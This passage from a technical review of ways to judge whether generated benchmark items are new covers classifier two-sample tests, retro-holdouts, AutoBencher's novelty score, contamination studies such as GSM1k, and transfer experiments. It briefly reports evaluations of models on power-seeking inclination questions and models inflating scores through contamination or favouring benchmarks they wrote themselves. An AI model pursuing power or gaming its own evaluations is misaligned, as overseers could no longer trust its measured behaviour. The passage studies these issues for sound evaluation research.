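Garg and colleagues describe no paraphrase control, although they had already put the original MBPP problems through the same rewording step as the generated ones to compare model scores fairly. Scoring the reworded MBPP problems against the originals would have shown how much measured novelty comes from rewording alone. The ranking of the sets stayed much the same with other embedding models and settings, so it is less likely to be an artifact of one embedding model. It could still reflect style, which all of the models may encode.

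### Classifier two-sample tests

Another way to compare two sets is to train a classifier to tell them apart. This avoids the need to choose a distance in advance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure. A researcher labels equal numbers of benchmark items 0 and generated items 1, shuffles them, and trains the classifier on one part. The classifier then labels the rest, which it has not seen. If both sets came from the same distribution, it could only guess, and its accuracy on n held-out items would vary around 50% with a standard error of

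√(1 / (4n))

With 200 held-out items, an accuracy above about 56% is therefore significant at the 5% level. The chance that the test detects a real difference is approximately

Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ε is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 50%, and z is 1.645 for a 5% test. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60% would give a significant result 64% of the time with 100 held-out items and 89% of the time with 200. With 1,000 items an accuracy of 53% is already significant, so researchers should report the accuracy as well as the p-value.

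A classifier that beats chance shows that the two sets differ, but not that the generated set contains a new type of task. In the shopping and travel example, a classifier that labels every travel problem as generated and every shopping problem as a benchmark item correctly labels 90% of the benchmark items and 50% of the generated ones. Its accuracy is 70%, even though the generator has written nothing unfamiliar. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used the test to distinguish machine-learning papers on different subjects, such as Bayesian methods and deep learning, and it succeeded every time.

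A model's writing style may be an even easier clue. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on linguistic features alone, without direct access to what the texts were about. The area under its ROC curve was above 0.9 for every kind of text in the study, which means it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one human text and one model text more than 90% of the time.

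In one collection of texts, *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) found an average cosine distance of 0.30 between model-written texts, 0.47 between human texts and 1.60 between a human text and a model-written one. InfoSynth's estimator gives its highest scores to this kind of pattern, where a tight group is far from everything else. General-purpose embeddings would probably show a smaller gap, since a cosine distance of 1.60 is a similarity of −0.60, and even unrelated texts usually have a similarity of around 0 or higher.

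### Items written to match a benchmark

Some researchers have had the opposite aim of writing new items that can't be told apart from those in an old benchmark. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, call such a set a retro-holdout. It stands in for the private test items that the benchmark's makers never set aside, so a model's lower score on it than on the public items suggests exposure to those public items. They wrote one by hand for the part of TruthfulQA that covers common misconceptions, without using a language model.

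The new set passed only if four tests found no significant difference between it and TruthfulQA. Models older than TruthfulQA had to score about equally well on both sets. The average similarity between items within each set had to be in line with the values from 10,000 random reshuffles of the two sets. A classifier based on the language model BERT had to do no better than chance at telling the two sets apart. People shown two original items and one new one also had to do no better than chance at picking the new one.

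| Test | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 53.7% | 50% |
| People, 230 attempts | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o in place of people | 28.0% | 33.3% |

The embedding test came closest to rejecting the set, with a p-value of 6.7% against a threshold of 5%. Passing doesn't prove that the sets are the same, as Haimes and colleagues acknowledge. The margin of error they report for the classifier is consistent with about 235 items. For that number of items, the power formula gives a 93% chance of detecting a classifier whose true accuracy is 60%, but less than a 50% chance if its true accuracy is 55%.

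Reaching this point took many revisions. The researchers found that the classifier often relied on the full stops at the ends of sentences. They switched to comparing the frequency of single words and word pairs, and recommend matching the number of answer options. Someone who used the same classifier to argue that a generated set is new could report a high accuracy that came from punctuation.

They also tested the 50 published items of GSM1k, which was written to match GSM8K. The classifier distinguished these from GSM8K by a small but significant margin, and the embedding test also found a difference. Even a set written to imitate a benchmark can therefore fail these tests, so failing them alone shows very little newness in a generated set.

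Averages can also mislead. *Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets* (Haimes, Philippon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and smaller project, compared the average embedding of TruthfulQA's misconceptions questions with those of two new sets. The similarity was 0.79 for questions written by GPT-4 and 0.70 for questions written by hand. The lower similarity is weak evidence that the human-written questions were more novel, because there were only 24 of them, and two random halves of that set had a similarity of only 0.61. The average of a small set is noisy, so comparisons need equal numbers of items.

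### Controlled damage

A researcher can find out what a measure responds to by changing a set in a known way. In *SynAE*, Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) did this with tests for AI agents that use software tools. In one experiment, they started with 200 sequences of user requests from BFCL, a benchmark for such agents. They either masked a share of the text and had a language model fill in the blanks, or replaced part of the set with copies of a single sequence.

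They then compared each altered set with the original. KNN-precision is the share of altered items that are close to some original item, and KNN-recall is the share of original items that are close to some altered item. Item A is close to item B if it is nearer to B than B's k-th nearest neighbour in B's own set. The Vendi Score measures diversity as an effective number of different items, ranging from 1 if all items are identical to the size of the set if they have nothing in common.

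| Change to the BFCL requests | KNN-precision | KNN-recall | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 22.2 |
| 10% masked and refilled | 71.5% | 90% | 26.7 |
| 50% masked and refilled | 64% | 92% | 30.6 |
| 90% masked and refilled | 22.5% | 80.5% | 37.6 |
| Half the set is one sequence | 99.5% | 92% | 8.1 |
| 90% of the set is one sequence | 99.5% | 95% | 1.7 |
| The whole set is one sequence | 100% | 0.5% | 1.0 |

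After 90% masking, few altered items were close to an original, and the set was more diverse than before. A set of new tasks would produce similar results, so low precision and high diversity can't distinguish new tasks from badly damaged old ones. With copies, precision stayed near 100% throughout, and even recall barely changed until the whole set was a single sequence. The Vendi Score didn't fall when copies made up 10% of the set, but it dropped to 14.4 at 30% and kept falling. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough.

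Some measures didn't change at all. In ACP, a benchmark of planning questions, masking up to 90% of the question left the reported Vendi Score at 10.8. The masking didn't cover the long description that comes with each question, and the score probably reflected only that description. Such a mistake is easy to miss unless someone deliberately damages the data and checks that the score changes.

The same approach would work for novelty, using decoys like those suggested for human reviewers. A researcher could make one set of altered MBPP problems for each of steps 1 to 4 and score each set against the originals. A useful measure should give low scores to rewordings and changed numbers, and higher scores to changed methods. If the rewordings score as high as the joined types, the measure is responding mainly to something other than method.

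### Separating style from content

The obvious way to reduce the effect of style is to have one model rewrite both sets with the same prompt before comparing them, but the result depends on the prompt. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that a classifier identified which collection of web text a passage came from with 87.4% accuracy. After GPT-4o-mini rewrote all the passages, accuracy fell to 83.2% with a prompt that kept the structure sentence by sentence, 79.5% with a looser prompt and 66.0% with the loosest. Much of the difference between the collections seems to have been in their format, which a close rewrite preserves.

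Even heavy rewriting leaves some differences between sets of text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that classifiers could still tell which model had written a response after another model had paraphrased it, summarised it or translated it into Chinese. Part of the remaining difference was in content, such as how much detail each model tends to include. If rewritten test items still differ from public benchmarks, the difference may come partly from the new methods a researcher is looking for, but it could also come from topic, length or difficulty.

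It is probably better to have the generator reword the benchmark items in its own style and format, then use the reworded items as the reference set. On the number line, suppose the generated items are at 10.5, 11.5 and 12.5. They score 2.83 against the original benchmark at 0, 1, 2 and 3. If rewording moves the benchmark to 10, 11, 12 and 13, they score 0, so the apparent novelty came entirely from the difference in style.

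The same idea works with a classifier. These accuracies are invented:

| Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generated items and original benchmark items | 95% |
| Reworded benchmark items and original benchmark items | 93% |
| Generated items and reworded benchmark items | 58% |

Here the classifier recognises the generator's style almost perfectly, but can barely tell the sets apart once both share that style. For the comparison in the second row, the reworded items should come from one half of the benchmark and the originals from the other. Otherwise a problem may appear in the training data and its rewording in the test data, and the shared content could distort the result. The researcher can also draw equal numbers of items from each topic and length range, to avoid mistaking a change in the mix for novelty.

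If the classifier still beats chance after all this, the items it most confidently labels "generated" can show where the two sets differ, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend inspecting them. A reviewer or an LLM judge can compare each one with its nearest neighbours in the benchmark. The items may be weighing puzzles, or they may be ordinary price calculations that all end with an instruction to round to two decimal places.

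## Patterns in model scores

Text comparisons, including InfoSynth's measure, don't require any model to attempt the items. Another approach largely ignores the text and compares different models' scores. Under this approach, a set is new if its scores give information about models that existing benchmarks don't. For example, if a model that usually ranks sixth ranks 15th on some new questions, we have learned something about that model, even if the questions look ordinary.

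### AutoBencher's novelty measure

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, turned this idea into a number. They first list the accuracy of each model on the new set, which gives the accuracy vector v. The same models' accuracies on earlier benchmarks form a table V, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A linear regression finds the weights θ and the constant b that best predict the new accuracies from the old ones:

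v̂ = Vθ + b

Novelty is then one minus the rank correlation between the predicted and actual accuracies:

novelty = 1 − rank correlation(v̂, v)

Suppose there are five models and one earlier benchmark. The best-fitting line predicts a new accuracy of 0.65 times the old one, plus 2.5.

| Model | Old accuracy | Predicted | Actual | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 35 | 40 | 5 | 4 |
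| B | 60 | 41.5 | 45 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 70 | 48 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 80 | 54.5 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 90 | 61 | 65 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation depends on the difference d between each model's two ranks. For M models it is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (M(M² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 6, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7 and the novelty is 0.3. All of the novelty comes from model C, which did much worse than expected. Kendall's rank correlation, which counts the pairs of models in the wrong order, would be 0.6, giving a novelty of 0.4. The AutoBencher paper doesn't specify which correlation it uses. The rankings it publishes for one history set give a novelty of about 0.22 with Spearman's and 0.37 with Kendall's.

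By this standard, even MMLU wasn't very new. Its ranking of models has a 94% correlation with the rankings from earlier benchmarks such as ARC, a set of school science questions. MMLU includes professional law and medicine, which ARC doesn't, but the models that did well on one also did well on the other. A benchmark can therefore cover a lot of new material and still have low novelty.

### How AutoBencher searches for new sets

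AutoBencher has GPT-4 Turbo propose topics within a field such as history and write about 50 questions on each. GPT-4 Turbo has access to Wikipedia articles while it writes, so it can write questions that it might not be able to answer without them. The models under test don't have this access. A topic qualifies only if its Wikipedia page has at least 500,000 views.

The search runs for eight rounds of five topics. After each round, GPT-4 Turbo sees how accurately a test model answered the questions on each topic, and it then tries to propose harder ones. This adaptive search looks only for difficulty, because measuring novelty would require scores from all 17 models. Novelty comes in at the end, when AutoBencher chooses the topic with the highest value of

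novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

Difficulty is the best model's error rate, and separability is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. AutoBencher then generates a larger set of questions on the chosen topic.

Li and colleagues compared the resulting sets with MMLU subjects in the same fields. They also gave the chosen topics to crowdworkers, who wrote about 50 questions on each using Wikipedia.

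| Novelty of | History | Economics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| AutoBencher without adaptive search | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| AutoBencher | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Crowdworkers' questions on AutoBencher's topics | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The paper's headline result is a rank correlation 27% lower than for human-made datasets. The 27% seems to be the average drop in the table, from 0.87 to 0.60, which is 27 percentage points.

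Gemini Pro ranked much lower on three chosen topics than it usually did in their subjects. In economics, it fell from sixth of the 17 models to 15th on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. In science, it fell from seventh to 14th on the Permian extinction, the most severe in Earth's history. In history, it fell from sixth to 16th on secret societies.

Li and colleagues conclude from the crowdworkers' questions that the failures AutoBencher found don't depend on who writes the questions. For Gemini Pro, this holds on only one of three topics. It came 15th again on Fordism, but on the crowdworkers' questions it was fifth on the Permian extinction and eighth on secret societies. Its earlier low rank on the Permian extinction may have had more to do with the particular questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote than with a gap in its knowledge. The average scores in the table don't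 show this, since novelty in science stayed at 0.39 while different models moved up and down.

The Fordism questions may well have revealed a gap in Gemini Pro's knowledge, but they too are a familiar type of task. One asks for a byproduct of Ford's decision to raise wages, and the answer is that his workers could afford to become customers. Like many MMLU questions, it tests factual recall.

### Limits of the formula

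The formula can give a novelty of zero even when a new set reverses the old ranking. If models with old accuracies of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on the new set, a regression with a negative slope predicts every new score exactly, as 140 minus the old accuracy, so the novelty is zero. Reporting the rank correlation between old and new scores as well, which is −1 here, would show the reversal.

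A regression can also fit too well. With five models and four earlier benchmarks, it has five numbers to adjust (four weights and a constant) and only five accuracies to match. It will almost always match them perfectly, even if the new scores are random, and novelty disappears. In less extreme cases, a regression on N benchmarks with M models explains, on average, a share of

N / (M − 1)

of the variance in random scores. For 17 models and seven benchmarks this is 44%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65 and a novelty of only 0.35. Against a single benchmark, random scores would have a novelty of around 0.8. Novelty scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of models and earlier benchmarks. A better method is to leave out one model at a time, fit the regression to the others, and predict the score of the missing model.

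Noise has the opposite effect and makes an ordinary set look new. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 70% and 73%. If each answers 50 questions and their errors are independent, the weaker model will score higher about 33% of the time and tie about 8% of the time. The published accuracies for Fordism are all multiples of 1/42, so that set probably had only 42 questions, although Li and colleagues describe final sets of 300 to 500. The eight models ranked sixth to 13th got between 23 and 25 questions right. Gemini Pro got 20, and four more correct answers would have moved it from 15th to a tie for eighth.

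A search that selects topics for high novelty scores also favors topics whose scores are high by chance. Li and colleagues found that the novelty score of a 50-question set varies with a standard deviation of about 0.095. If 20 topics all had a true novelty of 0.2, the highest measured score would on average be 0.2 + 1.87 × 0.095, or about 0.38. AutoBencher also considers difficulty and separability, so the effect on its choices is probably smaller. Still, the score used to select a topic can't be used as evidence that the topic is novel. That evidence has to come from fresh questions, and with 300 to 500 of them the standard deviation drops to about 0.035.

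Researchers can estimate how much of the novelty is noise by splitting the new set in half and checking how well the two halves agree on the models. If the halves have a correlation of 0.43, the formula used earlier for averaging raters gives the full set a reliability of 2 × 0.43 / 1.43, or 0.60. The correlation between old and new scores without noise is then approximately

observed correlation / √(reliability of new set × reliability of old set)

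Suppose the observed correlation is 0.70, and the reliability is 0.95 for the old benchmark and 0.60 for the generated tasks. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.70 / √(0.95 × 0.60), or 0.93. Novelty, measured as one minus the correlation, then falls from 0.30 to 0.07. The correction was designed for ordinary correlations, so it is only a rough guide for rank correlations.

### How predictable benchmark scores are

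Newer work suggests that few benchmarks would count as new by this standard. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and the use of tools. They had scores for 23.3% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. To predict the rest, they gave each model m two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark b two weights, w₁ and w₂, so that

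logit(score) ≈ u₁w₁ + u₂w₂

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%.

The predictions were tested by hiding some of the known scores. Predictions using two numbers per model were the most accurate, and half of them were within 4.6 percentage points of the true score. Among models with scores on the same benchmarks, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation in scores. A model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. The median error was 4.83 points for newly released models, whose other scores were predicted from earlier data and five of their own scores.

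This method avoids some of the problems with AutoBencher's regression because it predicts held-out scores and uses only two factors. It also provides a baseline for judging a generated set. If it can predict the scores on the set to within four or five points, the set is about as informative as an ordinary benchmark. If the typical error is 15 points, the scores are unusual, possibly because the set tests a new ability or because its answer key is faulty.

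A benchmark can be worth running even when its scores are predictable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running it can still show where a model fails, and that developers choose what to improve partly by looking at benchmark results. Benchmarks with predictable scores can also contain very different tasks. The five benchmarks include graduate-level science questions, programming contests and visual puzzles, which people would solve by different methods. Models that improve at one tend to improve at the others because developers make them larger and train them better in many areas at once.

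### New questions with old results

Some developers of question generators want model scores on their questions to match those on an existing benchmark. In *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) had language models write multiple-choice questions from a few Wikipedia pages on each of seven MMLU subjects. Models scored lower on the new questions than on MMLU, but their ranking by average score was identical.

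The agreement was much weaker for individual subjects, with a rank correlation between old and new scores of only 0.30 across 56 combinations of model and subject. Noise probably explains some of this weakness, and some subjects may have become harder than others. But the low correlation is a reason for caution about AutoBencher's results, which come from single topics. Each MMLU subject in this experiment might have looked quite novel on its own, although the averages showed nothing new about which models were better.

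BenchMaker produced a similar match without starting from source documents. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini short descriptions of the abilities to test, without mentioning any benchmark. The model wrote questions, checked its work and gradually made the questions harder. The scores of 12 models on these questions had correlations of 0.967 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, 0.935 with MATH and 0.958 with HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The distribution of words in the questions was quite different from that in MMLU-Pro.

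In both projects, agreement was a sign of success. The BenchMaker results also show that disagreement can be misleading. When GPT-4o mini simply wrote mathematics questions on request, many had errors, and the correlation with MATH was 0.687. After the developers added checks for mistakes and made other improvements, the correlation rose to 0.935. A measure like AutoBencher's would probably rate the first version as more novel than the finished one.

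BenchMaker also uses score patterns to compare individual items. It records which models answer each item correctly and defines the distance between two items as the share of models that get one right and the other wrong. If five models score right, right, wrong, right, wrong on one item and right, wrong, wrong, right, right on another, the distance is 2/5, or 0.4. The method assumes that items testing the same ability will produce similar patterns. Giving GPT-4o mini randomly chosen attributes to include made the wording of its mathematics questions more varied but hardly changed this distance (0.365 before and 0.360 after), so the questions apparently still tested much the same abilities.

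Difficulty distorts this measure. Two items that every model solves have a distance of zero, even if one is a weighing puzzle and the other is a question about the capital of France. The distance is informative only for items that some models get right and others get wrong.

### Lower scores on the same type of problem

GSM1k is the best-known example of scores changing when the type of task stayed the same. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. The researchers then selected problems whose answers were also similar in size to those in GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

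The team checked in several ways whether the two sets were equally difficult. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. But only 14 people took part, and their results varied so much that the true number for GSM1k could be about 11% lower than for GSM8K. Two models older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but they were so weak that they probably solved too few problems for this to show much.

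Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had partly memorised GSM8K. Models whose scores dropped more tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of the GSM8K test problems. The rank correlation was about 0.6, so this probability accounts for roughly 36% of the variation in rank. A model whose score didn't drop may still have seen the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop, and its developer is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems in general, even if they have seen the test.

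The drops have other possible explanations. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, notes that GSM1k may be harder in some way that nobody matched, or that some models may have adapted to the style of GSM8K without memorising its problems. The classifier test by Haimes and colleagues also suggests that the match was not perfect. Scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Braun proposes looking instead for signs of familiarity in a model's internal activity, but in tests on other data the method was too noisy to be conclusive.

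### Effects of the generator

Results changed even more on safety questions. In 2022 Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions about inclinations such as a desire for power. People wrote about a third of them and language models wrote the rest. When researchers compared the two kinds in 2024, Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 88% of the model-written questions but only 25% of the human-written ones. Across all 16 categories, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 14 points for GPT-3.5.

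Both sets were supposed to measure the same inclinations, so a gap this large is more likely to be an error than a real finding. Some of the model-written items had hints in the answer options, inconsistent formats or no question. The researchers also found that the answer key for the power-seeking category was inverted. If nobody corrected the key before the comparison, the 88% should have been 12%.

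The researchers then had a newer model regenerate the questions, and this time they also told it which topics the human-written questions covered. The average gaps shrank to two or three points, though the newer model wasn't solely responsible because the topic information changed too. Although the two sets of questions gave similar results, a simple classifier could still tell their text apart with 70% accuracy, down from 99%.

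A model can also have an advantage on a benchmark it generated. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared seven models on benchmarks those models had written. To measure this bias, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of all seven, then subtracted the same ratio for a human-written benchmark. For example, a model that scores 66% when the average is 60% has a ratio of 1.10. If its ratio on the human-written benchmark is 1.00, its bias is 0.10. On questions they had written, models had an average bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

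Wrong answer keys accounted for most of this bias, 67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, so the error counts as a correct answer. The rest of the bias came from the choice of questions and the wording style. Some models also did relatively badly on every generated benchmark. Yuan and colleagues traced this to contamination that had inflated those models' scores on the human-written benchmark.

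*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that, in machine translation, each model ranked itself first when it both wrote and graded the test. Asking for more varied text didn't remove this bias. With seven generators, a researcher could therefore get seven different rankings and mistake each for a new finding. AutoBencher is less affected by this bias. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its questions, but Claude models often did best on them, and the economics results were similarly novel when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions.

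### Separating the causes

Difficulty is probably the easiest cause to overlook. Suppose three models get 194, 192 and 190 of 200 questions right on an old benchmark. Their order could easily be due to luck. On harder questions of the same type they might score 60%, 75% and 70%, which is a new ranking and probably a more accurate one. The new set is useful, but a researcher could have got the same information by picking the hardest questions from the old benchmark. A drop in scores is even weaker evidence of novelty, since the YourBench questions were harder than MMLU's but kept the models in the same order.

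Each of the possible causes suggests a different comparison:

| Possible cause | What to test the models on | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Old items that the models find as hard as the new ones | The ranking changes in the same way |
| Contamination | Unpublished items that people write to match the old benchmark | The same models lose their advantage |
| Generator artefacts | Items of the new kind by people or another generator, with checked answers | The change disappears |
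| Task type | Two separately written sets of the new type | Both give the same ranking, which differs from the old one |

More than one cause can operate at once. AutoBencher's sets were harder than the MMLU subjects, had a different author, and required short written answers instead of multiple-choice ones. A model that handles multiple-choice questions unusually well would do worse relative to other models on such a set, even with equal knowledge of Fordism. Having people rewrite the questions tests for the effects of the generator but not of the answer format. To test for format effects, a researcher could remove the options from some MMLU questions and see whether the ranking changes.

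Even the pattern in the last row of the table can't establish a new task type by itself. Two separately written sets on Fordism might both show that Gemini Pro is weak on the subject, yet still test factual recall in the same way as MMLU. Conversely, a set of weighing puzzles could require a method that no GSM8K problem uses and still produce the same model ranking as GSM8K. Telling these cases apart requires examining how the items are solved.

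## Training on one set and testing on the other

Training a model on one set of items and testing it on another can show whether the two sets are solved in similar ways. A model trained on florist problems (15 roses at $4 each) should do better on the baker problem, but hardly any better at finding the light loaf with a balance. The experiment also needs a control benchmark from the same field, because training can improve a model's mathematics in general, or just make it more likely to answer in the right form. If training on one set raises scores on another far more than on the control, the two sets share something specific, even if it isn't apparent from their wording.

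### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's training data and also measured how such duplicates affect scores. They split three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on data related to one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves. The training data were exact copies of the items, semantic duplicates made with language models, or texts from Olmo 3's own training data that had a high cosine similarity to the items without duplicating them. For the first two kinds, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions to train on.

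The controls were TrueDetective (detective stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), and HumanEval for MBPP. The ranges in the table cover several versions of the training data.

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
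| | Similar texts | – | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| | Similar texts | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| | Similar texts | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

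MuSR gave the clearest result. The experiment used 250 murder mysteries, each written from a tree of facts that point to one of two suspects. The researchers made the semantic duplicates by having GPT-4 write a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing branches that didn't affect the answer. Training raised Olmo 3's scores by about 20 percentage points on both halves, so the model had learned how to solve this kind of mystery and not just the answers to particular ones. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the gains extend to a benchmark's unseen items but not to related benchmarks.

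The quality of the worked solutions also mattered. With GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher, the trained models scored 81% to 83%, close to the teacher's own 84.0%. Opus 4.5 itself scores 91.6%. The flat score on TrueDetective, the control, is limited evidence because Olmo 3 scored only about four points above guessing on it, and could have become somewhat better at detective stories without its score rising.

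Training on semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic. Training on a version with reordered clues, replaced categories (shapes instead of colours, for example) and reworded text lowered scores to about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the combined changes moved the puzzles and their solutions too far from the originals. Each changed puzzle still has the same logical structure as its original, so a lack of transfer doesn't prove that a task is of a new type. Olmo 3 had also already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, so it had seen many of the puzzles that were treated as unseen.

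On MBPP, training on exact copies mostly improved scores on the copied problems, while training on semantic duplicates improved scores about equally on both halves. The 7.2-point gain on unseen problems is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, so it could be chance. HumanEval scores rose more, by 11.7 points, or about 2.2 standard errors. MBPP and HumanEval may share many task types, which would fit HumanEval's low novelty score in InfoSynth. But the duplicates also included alternative solutions with a comment above each line of code, and these may have taught the model to work through programs more carefully in general. A second control, with programming problems of a clearly different type, would help separate these explanations.

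### Realistic amounts of duplication

Those models trained on little besides the duplicates. To test a more realistic amount, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are. Of the 0.1% of training texts closest to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates of it, or about 4 duplicates for each problem in every 10,000 training examples. They then took 10,000 ordinary examples and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. Since Olmo 3's data contained nothing like MuSR, these were the only duplicates in the training set.

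After ten passes through the data, the three models scored as follows on the 125 unseen mysteries:

| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores by 10 to 11 points compared with clean training. For Olmo 3, about half of that gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. The amount of duplication is also realistic only for individual items. Murder mysteries made up 5% of all the examples, which is a lot for such a narrow type, though basic Python exercises might well be that common.

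### Practice without duplicates

Scores can also rise when the training data contain no version of the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and others after. They estimated the newer models' lead, θ, from

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above the chance level r, α is how fast they rise from there, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. For the same computing power, newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

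The researchers then trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on the same set of about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark. The researchers concluded that the lead had come mostly from more training on these kinds of task, which they call training on the test task.

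Changing the format while keeping the same questions illustrates this. In a "cloze" test, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In a multiple-choice test, the model sees all the options and picks one.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, cloze | Newer models' lead, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points |
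| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points |

The newer models didn't know much more, but they were better at picking an answer from a list. Two sets of items can therefore show transfer just because both are multiple choice. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because part of the practice material was MetaMathQA. OMEGA (Sun et al.) lists MetaMath as based on GSM8K and MATH, so some of the practice problems may have been very similar to the test problems.

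### Transfer between task types

OMEGA's templates let researchers train a model on one known method and test it on another. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen models on problems such as counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon. The models improved notably on harder problems from the same template, such as counting the rectangles in a dodecagon. They improved much less on problems that combined two skills they had practised separately, and hardly at all on problems that needed a new strategy. The letter-counting problems belong to this last group, although the two versions are worded almost identically. This is good evidence that transfer depends more on method than on wording. But a lack of transfer therefore can't be used to distinguish step 4 of the five-step scale, where known types are joined, from step 5.

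Some transfer occurs even between tasks that seem unrelated. *RLHarness* (2026) reports what happened when a model trained on one of two visual reasoning tasks and then attempted four. The gains are in percentage points:

| Trained on | MetroMap-lite | TravelMap-lite | Fee-VL | Cancel-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetroMap-lite | 37.5 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Fee-VL | 6.5 | 2.5 | 27.0 | 9.9 |

The model trained on metro maps gained more on Fee-VL than on TravelMap-lite, the other map task. Some tasks are easier to improve at than others, and the scores aren't all on the same scale, so this doesn't show that metro maps have more in common with Fee-VL. It is safer to compare numbers within a column. Map training raised the TravelMap-lite score twice as much as Fee-VL training did, which fits the idea that the two map tasks share a type. But map training also raised the Fee-VL score about a third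 as much as training on Fee-VL itself did (9.3 / 27.0).

Other experiments have found that training on one kind of task can lower scores on others. In *Vero* (2026), training on a single category of visual task often left scores in other categories unchanged or lower. Training on captioning and instruction following lowered scores in all five other categories, by 2.1 to 7.7 points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the extent of transfer between fields as "actively debated". There is no standard figure for how much unrelated training helps, so each study has to measure it.

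### Partial tests of generated items

Two published studies trained models on a benchmark and then tested them on items generated from it. The goal in both was protection against contamination, not new task types.

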